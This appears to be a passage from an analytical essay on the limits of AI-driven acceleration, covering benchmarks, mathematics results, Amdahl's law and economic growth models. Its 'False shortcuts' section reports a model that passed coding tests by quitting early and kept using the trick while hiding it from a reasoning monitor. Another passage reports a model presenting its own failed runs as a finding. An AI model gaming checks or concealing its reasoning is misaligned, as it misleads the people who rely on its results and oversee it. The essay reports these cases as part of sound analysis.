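Jobs also mix tasks that are hard for people with tasks that are hard for machines, and these are often different. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that computers could play draughts well but could not see or move as well as a one-year-old. He attributed this pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution, which had hundreds of millions of years to perfect seeing and moving. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, so people are not very good at it and find it difficult.

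Erdil uses the paradox to predict that AI will first master tasks where it has a lot of data and people have no especially efficient way of doing them. He therefore expected scientific reasoning to be among the easier things to automate, although an influential study of jobs had treated scientific skill as protection against language models. By the same logic, designing a molecule should be easier for AI than handling laboratory mice or noticing that a trial volunteer is too frightened to mention a side effect.

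### Mathematics

Results in mathematics since then fit Erdil's prediction well. In an interview that Epoch AI published in January 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that models had not really succeeded at problems that require creativity. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

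djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, measured how unusual the year had been. The analysis ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, then counted how many had fallen. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four.

A ranking by mentions measures how much attention a problem gets, which is only loosely related to how hard or useful the problem is. AI companies also have good reason to aim at famous problems. Still, many capable people had tried and failed to solve these problems, so the count is good evidence that AI can find routes people missed.

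Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. So AI does not seem to be mostly disproving claims by searching through examples until one fails, which would be less impressive.

OpenAI's release of 372 results on 6 October 2026 gives some idea of how often AI fails. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had tried about 4,000 open problems. Of the 372 results, 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. That is about 230 full solutions, or 6% of the problems tried. Each result took around three hours of the computing that ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscribers use, which Leech and colleagues price very roughly at $100 to $1,000. A 6% success rate is enough to transform a field when each attempt is that cheap and a failure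 harms nobody. The same rate in choosing which molecules to put into human trials would be slightly worse than the drug industry's current rate.

Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results, though he expected some to follow. Mathematics also requires no laboratory and nobody's permission, so an AI can take any easier route it finds.

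### Freelance work and a new game

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark that is closer to ordinary work. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, data analysis and game development. Half had taken the freelancer more than about 11 hours. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer did. People then compare the two results and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good. The score is the share of projects where they say yes.

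The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, or six projects out of 240. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, or about 99 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both only slightly older, scored about 21%.

This is probably the best evidence that scaled ability extends beyond tasks with an answer key, because no program can check whether a client would like an animation. But freelance projects are tidier than most work. Somebody has already decided what the business needs, separated it from everything else and written it down. Mazeika and colleagues also left out projects that required working in a team or talking with the client during the work. A drug programme has few such self-contained pieces, and the people running it have to work out where each piece begins and ends.

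Besiroglu said in 2025 that he would change his mind substantially if a system could download a game too new to appear in its training data and play it to the end. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a result close to this. Within six months, leading models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Epoch's researchers suspected that the models knew the game from a decade of online discussion, so they also tested models on its sequel, which came out in 2026. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, compared with about 95% for the best human players. That is impressive for a new game, but knowledge of the original must have helped, and Besiroglu had in mind games that nobody had discussed in any form.

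### Work at a research organisation

Epoch also tested AI on its own staff's jobs. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a senior researcher, gave AI three tasks, mostly from his own work, and it failed all of them. In the autumn, Epoch gave six leading models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools and planning research. Mantell and Stewart explain that each model received about as much background as a new employee, with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

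Staff then graded the work against the requirements they would set for a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these requirements on average. The researchers would still have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and gave them too little room to write their answers, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

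That mistake would be serious in a drug programme. Bad storage can make a drug look ineffective, and a researcher has to suspect the storage before anyone can check it.

In the November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong found that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Benchmark scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a model does this work. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and prefer their own work to better work by people.

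Epoch is one small organisation, and its staff judged the work by their own taste. A single attempt without feedback is also a harsher test than most people face in their first week at a job. Failing every task with a score of 82% is much closer to success than failing every task with a score of 20%. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try, and staff now partly automate that step.

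### Easy questions and unreliable answers

Part of the gap may come from mistakes on things people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are simple for people, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a question counted as solved only if a model got it right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions, the average fell to 86%.

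Small error rates matter more in long jobs. If a job has 20 steps, each step has a 97% chance of being right, and no mistake is corrected, the whole job goes right only 54% of the time. People also make mistakes, but they often notice them. GPT-6 Astra saw that 22% of its answers were empty and drew the wrong conclusion, so AI may be weaker at recognizing its mistakes than at carrying out the steps.

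Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these mistakes than with text, as Moravec's paradox would predict. This matters for shortcuts because a more intelligent system would mostly bring more reasoning to a task, and that doesn't help much if the system has misread what it sees.

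### Measuring messiness

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the effect of messiness directly in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Kwa, West and colleagues took a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and counted how many of 16 features common in real work each one had, such as mistakes that cannot be undone, surroundings that change during the task and the lack of a clear score. They found that each extra feature lowered the models' success rate by roughly 8%, after allowing for how long the task took people.

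None of the tasks scored more than 8 out of 16 for messiness, while the researchers thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Nobody can tell from these data whether the effect stays the same, grows or fades at the messy end of the scale, where most complex human activities are. The models were also much weaker than today's, but they had improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones. If that has continued, AI will become good at messy work later than at tidy work, and no particular level of messiness will stop it improving.

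### An AI shopkeeper

Running even a tiny business also involves customers who want something from the system. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices, dealt with suppliers and talked to customers. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), it ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and let customers talk it into discounts. The shop's funds fell from $1,000 to less than $800.

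A second phase later that year used newer models, better record-keeping software and another AI as manager, and the shop mostly stopped losing money. Some of the improvement came from ordinary procedures, such as having the system check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Customers could still persuade the system to consider bad ideas, including an onion contract that would have broken a 1958 American law.

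None of this is hard in the way that proving the Riemann hypothesis is, and a newsagent with no mathematical talent would have taken the $100. The evidence from the shop is now old, and today's models would very likely run it better. Erdil gives a good reason not to read too much into such failures. He points out that a 2016 list of what AI could do, by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, left out programming, mathematics and answering questions, all of which models could do by 2025.

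### Whether a quick check explains the difference

The whole pattern may arise because mathematical proofs are easy to check and shopkeeping decisions are not. Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on open-ended tasks and its performance on verifiable ones, whose results someone can check quickly, cheaply and reliably.

A reliable check helps both in training and in use. Developers train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to the attempts that passed. When the model is in use, a check lets someone keep the rare success and discard the rest. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one solution. Without a check, the user has 300 answers and no way to tell which are the roughly three correct ones.

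Of OpenAI's 372 results, 42% came with complete proofs that a computer can check. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, OpenAI had already withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired another 14. An error of reasoning in a drug programme can take much longer to find, sometimes until Phase III trials.

The same advantage appears in software. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. One engineer supervising Claude moved about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months. The engineer who did most of the work estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that the job would once have taken a team a year or two. Hobbyists have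 also been reconstructing the source code of old video games. According to TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026), this work suits AI agents because a program can compare each result with the original.

In all three rewrites, an existing program showed what the new one had to do. When someone commissions new software, much of the work is finding out what they want, and no test can settle that. The rewrites also followed the usual process, only faster, since all the code still had to be written and tested. They are therefore strong evidence that this process can be sped up, but weaker evidence that there are shortcuts through it.

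How easily a task can be checked doesn't fully explain how well models do on it. The Remote Labor Index has no automatic check, yet the top score rose sixteenfold in 13 months. Models still get some questions in *Humanity's First Exam* wrong because they misread pictures, even though the answers are easy to mark. Mathematics and programming are both checkable, but Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics while trailing Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Checkability is probably the biggest factor, followed closely by the amount of suitable training data. The two are hard to separate because developers can more easily produce data for tasks that are easy to check.

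### False shortcuts

Where nobody can check the real goal, developers have to train on something that stands in for it, and so run into Goodhart's law.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI describe training a model to write programs and rewarding it when its code passed a set of tests. The model discovered that it could make the program quit before all the tests had run, which the training system recorded as a pass. The researchers found out because a second model was reading the first one's written reasoning, and they fixed the flaw. In later experiments, when they penalised the model for writing about such tricks, it often kept using them but stopped mentioning them.

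Quitting early is a much easier way to pass, and an intelligent system will tend to find such routes. A system that designs molecules to score well in a computer model of a protein could likewise exploit an error in that model, and a company might not discover this until the drug failed in patients. A more intelligent system is better at finding both real shortcuts and false ones, and if the false ones are easier to find, training will reward those.

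Milder versions are common. In the SWE-bench test, models fix reported bugs in real software and a program grades the fixes. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites a finding that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes the grader accepts. Those fixes pass the tests but may be badly written or cause problems elsewhere. A company that relied on the grader would think its model was nearly twice as useful as it is.

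### Learning each job or learning to learn

For most jobs there isn't even a bad grader, let alone a large set of examples. Reed thinks that if the internet had never existed, AI developers would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to make AI as good at programming as it is now, and that AI is in roughly this position for most other work. People have published plenty of advice about raising money for a company or negotiating with an armed group, but almost no step-by-step records of anyone doing it. He compares training on advice to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Code is unusual because the text on the internet is the work itself.

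Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a dinner with a biologist whose work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher there said this was a standard image problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thought this missed the point, because the next laboratory prepares its slides differently and each person's job contains hundreds of such small judgements, which change from day to day. Patel argues that employers value people because nobody has to build a training programme for each judgement.

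He drew a dilemma from this. AI companies were paying experts to create practice tasks for tools such as web browsers and spreadsheets. If models will soon learn on the job as people do, that effort is mostly pointless, and if they won't, human-level AI is not close. But a company might pay for those tasks simply to have a better product to sell next year, which weakens the dilemma. Patel also accepted that it makes sense to teach models common tools once instead of in every workplace. At the time he expected human-level learning on the job to take another 5 to 10 years, but he has since made his forecasts much shorter.

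Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that the lack of job data will delay such an explosion only briefly. It distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess is useless at Go, but AlphaZero, the algorithm behind it, can learn either game. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was first used to process text but also works for images, sound and robots. Doctors can't do physicists' jobs, but both learned with the same kind of brain. Millions of examples per job are therefore necessary only with today's inefficient algorithms, and an AI with a better one could learn from about as much experience as a person gets.

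Forethought expects automated AI research to find such an algorithm, so its conclusion depends on that research going well. It is unsure how much the efficiency of training from scratch has improved so far. If the algorithm is found, Forethought thinks the data could be collected quickly. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience in each one. Companies might refuse to take part because their know-how sets them apart from competitors. Forethought answers that AI companies could pay them more than that know-how earns, or train a model for each company that no other company may use. It guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year.

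Reed answers that even an AI with a better algorithm, one that learns a thousand times more from each example, would still need examples to learn from. He also doubts that an AI confined to a data centre could tell which of two learning algorithms was better without real problems to test them on. Forethought replies that computers already offer a huge variety of tasks, from accounting software to online games. An algorithm that copes with all of those will probably cope with one more, and developers can try it on some real jobs as they go. That seems right about learning ability. Epoch's test is a useful check on how far that ability has progressed, since each model received the background material a new employee would get. Given many examples of Epoch's house style, Fable 5.1 designed a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one.

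Reed's other argument, that some information does not exist until somebody acts, is harder to answer with recordings. Nobody knows how customers will respond to a new product before it goes on sale, often not even the customers. Reed prepares for weeks for a board game that lasts about twelve hours, and finds his plans worthless within minutes because the other players do things he had not imagined. Similarly, an AI could have every recording of every drug company's staff and still not know how patients would take to a medicine unlike any before it.

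Four months is also a short time in many jobs. The recordings might miss an accountant's busy season, and someone who manages a ten-year drug programme would record about a thirtieth of it. Recordings from 1,000 people at different stages would cover every part of the process, but none would show both a decision in year two and the failure it caused in year nine. Companies' archives could fill in some of that, if they kept good records and were willing to share them.

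Even a complete set of recordings would mainly teach an AI the usual way of doing the job. To find a shortcut, it would have to know which steps it could skip, and the people in the recordings skip very few. A system watching cooks prepare bitter manioc would see them soak and toast it every time, and would never see what happens when someone skips those steps.

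## How other inputs limit what intelligence can add

An AI that knew which steps it could skip would still need equipment, materials and time for the rest. Amodei thinks people should routinely ask "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" Economists ask the same question about adding workers, land or machines, and the answer depends on which input is scarce.

### Amodei's five limits

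Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can add: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, intrinsic complexity, constraints from humans and physical laws. The human constraints include laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts, although all of them work. As examples of physical limits, a chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before it becomes unreliable, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

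Amodei regards physical laws as absolute. He expects the other limits to constrain intelligence heavily at first and less later, as it finds ways around them. For example, physicists who lack data could build a bigger accelerator. Biologists could invent a way to learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals. Governments could create places where clinical trials involve less bureaucracy.

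The cells in a dish are a shortcut because they remove the need for the scarce input, whereas a bigger accelerator only provides more of it. Either can take a long time. For example, CERN's member states approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and it produced its first collisions in 2009.

Amodei expects the most from new tools for biology. He guesses that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, and that these discoveries could come at least ten times as often. The same few people make many of them, often in small projects that nobody expected much from, which suggests that skill matters more than money or luck. Some discoveries also seem to have come late. Amodei writes that biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a system bacteria use to defend themselves against viruses, but took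 another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

Most of the delay between the discovery of CRISPR and its use in gene editing came from a lack of data. Japanese researchers noticed the odd, repetitive DNA in 1987 but didn't know what it was for. In 2005 Francisco Mojica and others worked out that it was probably a defence against viruses, because pieces of it matched virus DNA in public databases. Experiments confirmed this in 2007, and the editing tool followed in 2012. Cleverer biologists might have saved some of the seven years after 2005, but in 1987 they would have had very few virus sequences to compare with the DNA.

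### When part of the work takes a fixed time

Suppose a project takes ten years, with four spent on thinking and six on experiments and construction that nobody can speed up. An AI that thinks ten times as fast cuts the four years to about five months, so the project takes 6.4 years. An AI that thinks instantly finishes in six. The general formula is

speed-up = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*k*)

Here *p* is the share of the time spent on thinking and *k* is how many times faster the thinking becomes. If *p* is 0.4, thinking 10 times faster makes the whole activity about 1.56 times faster, and no value of *k* can make it more than 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share.

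This limit applies to faster thinking, but better thinking can also shorten the time spent waiting for studies. Suppose the six years consist of three two-year studies, and a wiser choice at the start would have made two of them unnecessary. A system that thinks instantly and chooses well would then finish in two years, five times as fast as people would. It still runs a study, so it hasn't taken a shortcut, but it beats the limit of 1.67 because some of the six years assumed to be fixed came from mistakes. Anyone who relies on such a limit therefore has to estimate how much waiting would remain if nobody made a bad choice.

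### How easily one input replaces another

Many projects are less rigid than this, because more of one input can partly make up for less of another. A careful analysis of old data may save an experiment, and a better design may need less steel. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that gives the output from a set of inputs. A common one is

*Y* = [*aI*^*ρ* + (1 − *a*)*E*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

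*Y* is output, *I* is intelligence, and *E* is everything else, such as experiments, equipment and materials. The weight on intelligence, *a*, is between 0 and 1. The number *ρ* (rho) describes how easily one input replaces the other and determines the elasticity of substitution, *σ* (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − *ρ*). When *ρ* is 0, the formula would divide by zero, so economists use the value it approaches, which is *Y* = *I*^*a* × *E*^(1 − *a*).

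If *a* is 0.5 and both inputs start at 1, output also starts at 1. If intelligence then rises a hundredfold and nothing else changes, output rises to about 2 when *σ* is 0.5, to 10 when *σ* is 1 and to about 30 when *σ* is 2. Output can never exceed 2 when *σ* is 0.5, however much intelligence rises, but it has no upper limit when *σ* is 1 or 2.

The three cases look almost the same when the change is small. If intelligence doubles, output rises by 33%, 41% or 46%. Economists mostly have data on small changes, so they can easily misjudge *σ* and then be badly wrong about a hundredfold change. Intelligence also has no natural unit, so they have to decide what doubling it means before they can estimate the effect on output.

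### Research as a set of tasks

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) avoids that problem by counting tasks instead. He treats research as a set of tasks, such as choosing a question, collecting data and testing a compound, and assumes that managers spend a fixed budget as productively as they can. The effect of AI on the speed of progress then depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress, which is *σ* again, now between tasks.

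He bases the value of *σ* on his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The tasks were complements in every field, and the median *σ* was about 0.5. The study compared teams made up of different people, so it is only indirect evidence about what happens when a machine becomes superb at part of the work.

His results are easiest to follow in the extreme case where AI becomes infinitely productive at its tasks. Let *h* be the share of the original budget spent on tasks AI still cannot do. With *σ* at 0.5, progress becomes 1/*h*² times as fast. One factor of 1/*h* comes from the AI's tasks no longer limiting progress, and the other comes from managers moving the money saved on those tasks to the remaining ones.

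About a third of research spending in rich countries goes on things other than labour. If machines became infinitely productive at everything this third pays for, *h* would be two-thirds and progress would be 2.25 times as fast. But much of it pays for buildings, materials and equipment such as telescopes, which intelligence can't replace directly. If machines became infinitely productive at only half of what it pays for, *h* would be five-sixths and progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

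Research speeds up much more once AI takes over work that people do. If machines became infinitely productive at all their existing tasks and at a quarter of the human ones, progress would be four times as fast. At 90% of the human tasks, it would be 225 times as fast. To make a field progress ten times as fast, AI has to take over roughly half of the human tasks, however capable it is. If it takes over 80% of them, machines need to become only about ten times as productive as they are now to reach the same speed. An AI that is good at nearly every task would therefore speed up research more than one that is infinitely good at a few.

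Jones expects a superintelligence to speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, because nearly all the work is thinking. He expects perhaps only a modest speedup in drug development and particle physics, because experiments are a large part of both. These are examples, and he does not calculate separate results for each field. Progress in mathematics has since largely matched his expectation, with nearly a third of the field's most-discussed open problems solved in six months of 2026. His prediction about drugs will take longer to test.

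He also argues from experience that bottlenecks are strong. Inverting the matrix for one large statistical analysis would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, but economists do not understand the economy millions of times better than before. Telescopes and microscopes improved on the human eye by similarly large factors. Bronwyn Hall, who commented on the paper, similarly observed that computers transformed key tasks in particle physics but people still do a large share of the important ones. New tools can create new work for people, so changing the method sometimes adds steps.

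The same limit applies when fields combine. People depend on many organs, so a cure for one disease leaves them exposed to others. By common estimates, a cure for every cancer would add only about three years to American life expectancy. Jones calls this a double bottleneck and argues from it that even very fast progress in several fields might not speed up overall progress much. A drug that slowed ageing would get around part of this problem, because it could delay many diseases at once.

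Jones allows that AI could still matter a lot. If it raised annual productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6%, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's, instead of about 15 times.

### Weak links in the economy

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in cold weather, although nearly everything else on board worked. Economists call such parts weak links, and some think most production depends on them. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones argues that growth will speed up greatly only after AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links. Computers can invert a matrix very quickly, he writes, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones accepts that AI will keep improving very rapidly but expects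 it to add only modestly to growth in the medium term.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, try to measure how much weak links limit output. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks (*σ*) at 0.3 and suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at all work done at a computer, which they estimate is a third of the economy. In that scenario, output rises by only about 18%.

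That figure assumes that nothing else changes, so the people who used to do this work add nothing elsewhere. If they all moved to the remaining human jobs, those jobs would have twice as many workers, and if they did the work as well as the people already there, the same formula would give a gain of about 48%. Retraining an accountant as a nurse takes years, so the lower figure is a better guide to the first year or two than to the following decade.

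Their best evidence for weak links is spending on computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to information technology has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing power could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have bought so much more of it as it got cheaper that its share would have risen.

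Published estimates of *σ* vary more than this suggests. Jones and Tonetti cite an average of 0.3 from a review by Gechert and colleagues, along with higher estimates by Young and by Oberfield and Raval. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a range from Knoblach and colleagues. The last column of the table below shows how high output could go in the earlier example, where it starts at 1, if intelligence grew without limit.

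| Estimate | Inputs compared | *σ* | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gechert and colleagues | Capital and labour | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Young | Capital and labour | 0.4 to 0.5 | 1.6 to 2 |
| Oberfield and Raval | Capital and labour | 0.5 to 0.7 | 2 to 5 |
| Knoblach and colleagues | Capital and labour | 0.45 to 0.87 | 1.8 to about 100 |
| Ahmadpoor and Jones | People in research teams | About 0.5 | 2 |

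The ceiling could therefore be anywhere from slightly above today's output to a hundred times that. None of these studies measured how well intelligence replaces experiments or equipment. Jones and Tonetti point out that estimates for capital and labour are, if anything, too high for their purpose, because they include the effect of firms moving whole tasks from people to machines. The choice of model can matter even more than the data. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used records from four AI companies and found that computing power and researchers were strong substitutes in one model but had a *σ* of about zero in another.

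Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth. If AI continues the general pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential work always requires people. Infinite income is a sign that the model leaves something out, such as land. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts growth in the fastest scenario at 13% by 2040 but predicts that it will be at least 30%, because automation will come earlier than the economists expect.

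Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raises a more basic objection. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern. In reality, the worse a bottleneck becomes, the more money there is in removing it, so inventors would concentrate there. Coey admits that suggesting such a change is much easier than building a model with it.

### Models that keep the recipe fixed

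All these models hold fixed which tasks production requires and how much each one matters. They calculate how much output rises when AI does some of the tasks better. A shortcut changes what the models hold fixed, so they cannot show how many shortcuts exist.

In the early 1950s, a hospital that treated polio needed nurses and iron lungs, the machines that breathed for paralysed patients. Cleverer doctors would have added little without more of both. American polio cases peaked at nearly 58,000 in 1952. A vaccine arrived in 1955, and by 1962 there were fewer than 1,000 cases a year. The vaccine's inventors had made most of the polio nurses' work unnecessary, rather than finding a way to do it faster.

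In Benjamin Jones's formula, removing a task has the same effect as doing it infinitely well, because either way the task no longer limits the result. The formula can therefore represent a shortcut. But people usually estimate *h*, the share of the work that AI leaves to others, by asking which tasks AI can do. This can miss shortcuts, because an AI that can't do a task may still find a way to make it unnecessary. For example, an AI that can't nurse patients might design a vaccine that prevents people from getting sick and needing care.

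In the production function, with *σ* at 0.5 and intelligence already at 100, even infinite intelligence would raise output by only 1%. But a recipe that relies less on experiments and equipment, reducing their weight from 0.5 to 0.1, would raise output from about 2 to about 9 with no increase in either input.

Jones and Tonetti allow for new methods, but only as better ways of doing the same tasks. Their example is tilling soil, which farmers did by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. But many farmers have stopped tilling altogether. They kill weeds with herbicide and plant straight into unbroken ground, and by 2017 they were doing this on more than 100 million acres in the United States.

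Jones and Tonetti's data collection also hides such changes. They asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. For cars, they told it to include only tasks that were part of the work in 1950 and still are today. That makes sense for measuring automation, but it leaves out every task that has disappeared. One example they gave it was engine assembly, but building an electric car doesn't involve assembling a petrol engine.

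Finding new recipes has its own bottlenecks, however. Polio researchers could not make a vaccine in quantity until 1949, when John Enders and colleagues learned to grow the virus in tissue other than nerve cells. The field trial in 1954 then involved about 1.8 million children. The shortcut in treating polio therefore depended on slow laboratory work, volunteers and a year of waiting for results. An AI that looks for new recipes will often face similar delays, so the limits in these models still apply to the search.

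### How often people find another recipe

Patel asked Erdil and Besiroglu for a historical case in which a war or another shock cut off a key input and people had to manage without it. Erdil answered that materials often replace one another quite well. A country without aluminium could build aircraft from a worse metal and accept higher fuel use. He expects labour and capital to be much harder to substitute for each other, and compares them to an army's leadership and its soldiers, because a brilliant general with 100 men won't achieve much.

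The history of rubber mostly supports him. In early 1942 Japan captured the plantations that supplied about 90% of America's natural rubber. American production of synthetic rubber went from under 10,000 tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1944. But German chemists had invented the main type in 1929, so the Americans already had a recipe. They lacked factories, and the government spent about $700 million on them. Even then, heavy truck tyres needed some natural rubber because synthetic tyres overheated, and aircraft tyres still rely on it.

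Nitrogen took longer because nobody had a good method for getting it from the air. Farmers and makers of explosives depended on nitrate from the deserts of Chile. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that these deposits would run out and urged chemists to find such a method. Fritz Haber showed in 1909 that nitrogen and hydrogen would combine into ammonia at high pressure, and BASF opened the first factory to use the process in 1913. Ammonia made this way now helps grow food for roughly half of humanity.

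Haber and his rivals used the theory of heat to calculate the temperatures and pressures at which the reaction that makes ammonia could work. They could not use it to predict which catalyst would make the reaction fast enough, so a team at BASF tried thousands of mixtures to find a cheap and durable one. The first large reactors then burst because hydrogen weakened the steel, and Carl Bosch had to design a new kind of lining. A far more intelligent chemist might have needed fewer trials and foreseen the problem with the steel. But the factory would still have needed coal, compressors and reactors to replace Chilean nitrate.

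A list of famous substitutes is weak evidence of how often people find one, because failures are easy to forget. In the late 1920s Thomas Edison looked for a plant that could supply rubber within the United States. His staff tested thousands of species, and he chose goldenrod, a common wildflower, but it never became a commercial source. During World War II the government also paid scientists to grow rubber from guayule, a desert shrub, which supplied only a tiny part of what the country needed.

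To estimate a rate, someone would have to choose the cases before knowing how they turned out. A historian could take 200 industrial and medical processes from handbooks printed in 1950, list their steps, and check which steps had disappeared by 2000. For each step that had, the historian would measure the time between when the knowledge behind the new method became available and when the method appeared. A long gap would suggest that people could have found the method sooner with more intelligence, while a short one would suggest that they had been waiting for data or tools. The results would depend a good deal on judgement, since the gap for CRISPR is short if counted from 2005 but long if counted from 1987.

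AI makes a more direct test possible. A developer could train a model only on text written before 1900 and ask it how to replace Chilean nitrate. The test would have to include both problems that people later solved and problems they never solved. Otherwise, a model that confidently proposed a new route for everything would appear to succeed. The test would also show only whether the model could suggest a route, because the model would have no way to try out catalysts in 1900.

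### Growth from scaling everything at once

Erdil and Besiroglu use complementarity to argue against an explosion driven by intelligence alone, which they compare to a "horsepower explosion". But they also think AI could make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, about ten times as fast as usual. In 2023 they gave about even odds that widespread automation followed by such growth would happen this century. These views are consistent because they think the economy is short of many things at once, so, as Erdil told Patel, "you need to scale everything at once."

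Erdil's example is the light bulb. The idea of heating something until it glows is simple, but Edison had to try a great many filaments to find one that lasted. American homes then had no electricity, so he also had to build power stations and lay cables. Besiroglu makes a similar point about solar panels. In 2005, nobody had a design for the panels of 2025, because manufacturers learned to improve panels by making them. On this view, better ideas and more equipment depend on each other, so an AI that produced only ideas would soon run short of equipment.

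They argue that AI makes labour something companies can build. Today an economy can double its machines within a decade or so but not its workers, and machines are worth little without people to run them. If AI can do people's jobs, investment can increase both machines and labour. China grew by about 10% a year for long periods by accumulating capital and adopting new technology, without a comparable increase in its workforce.

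Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 paper gives three reasons to expect very fast growth from AI workers. The most important is that everyone can use the same idea at once. Doubling all the workers and machines should roughly double output, and the extra researchers among them also produce new ideas, so output more than doubles. For most of history, richer societies also had more children, and growth sped up over the centuries. This feedback loop broke when people in rich countries began to have smaller families, and AI workers would restore it. Even allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would accelerate if doubling the workers and machines raised output by as little as 60%.

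Their next argument does not depend on new ideas. From estimates of how much computing a human brain does, they calculated that hardware to run an AI as productive as an average American worker might cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that reinvested a fifth of its output could grow by 30% a year. The estimate is very rough. If the brain does ten times as much computing as they assumed, the result no longer holds at 2023 prices, although they expected hardware to keep getting cheaper.

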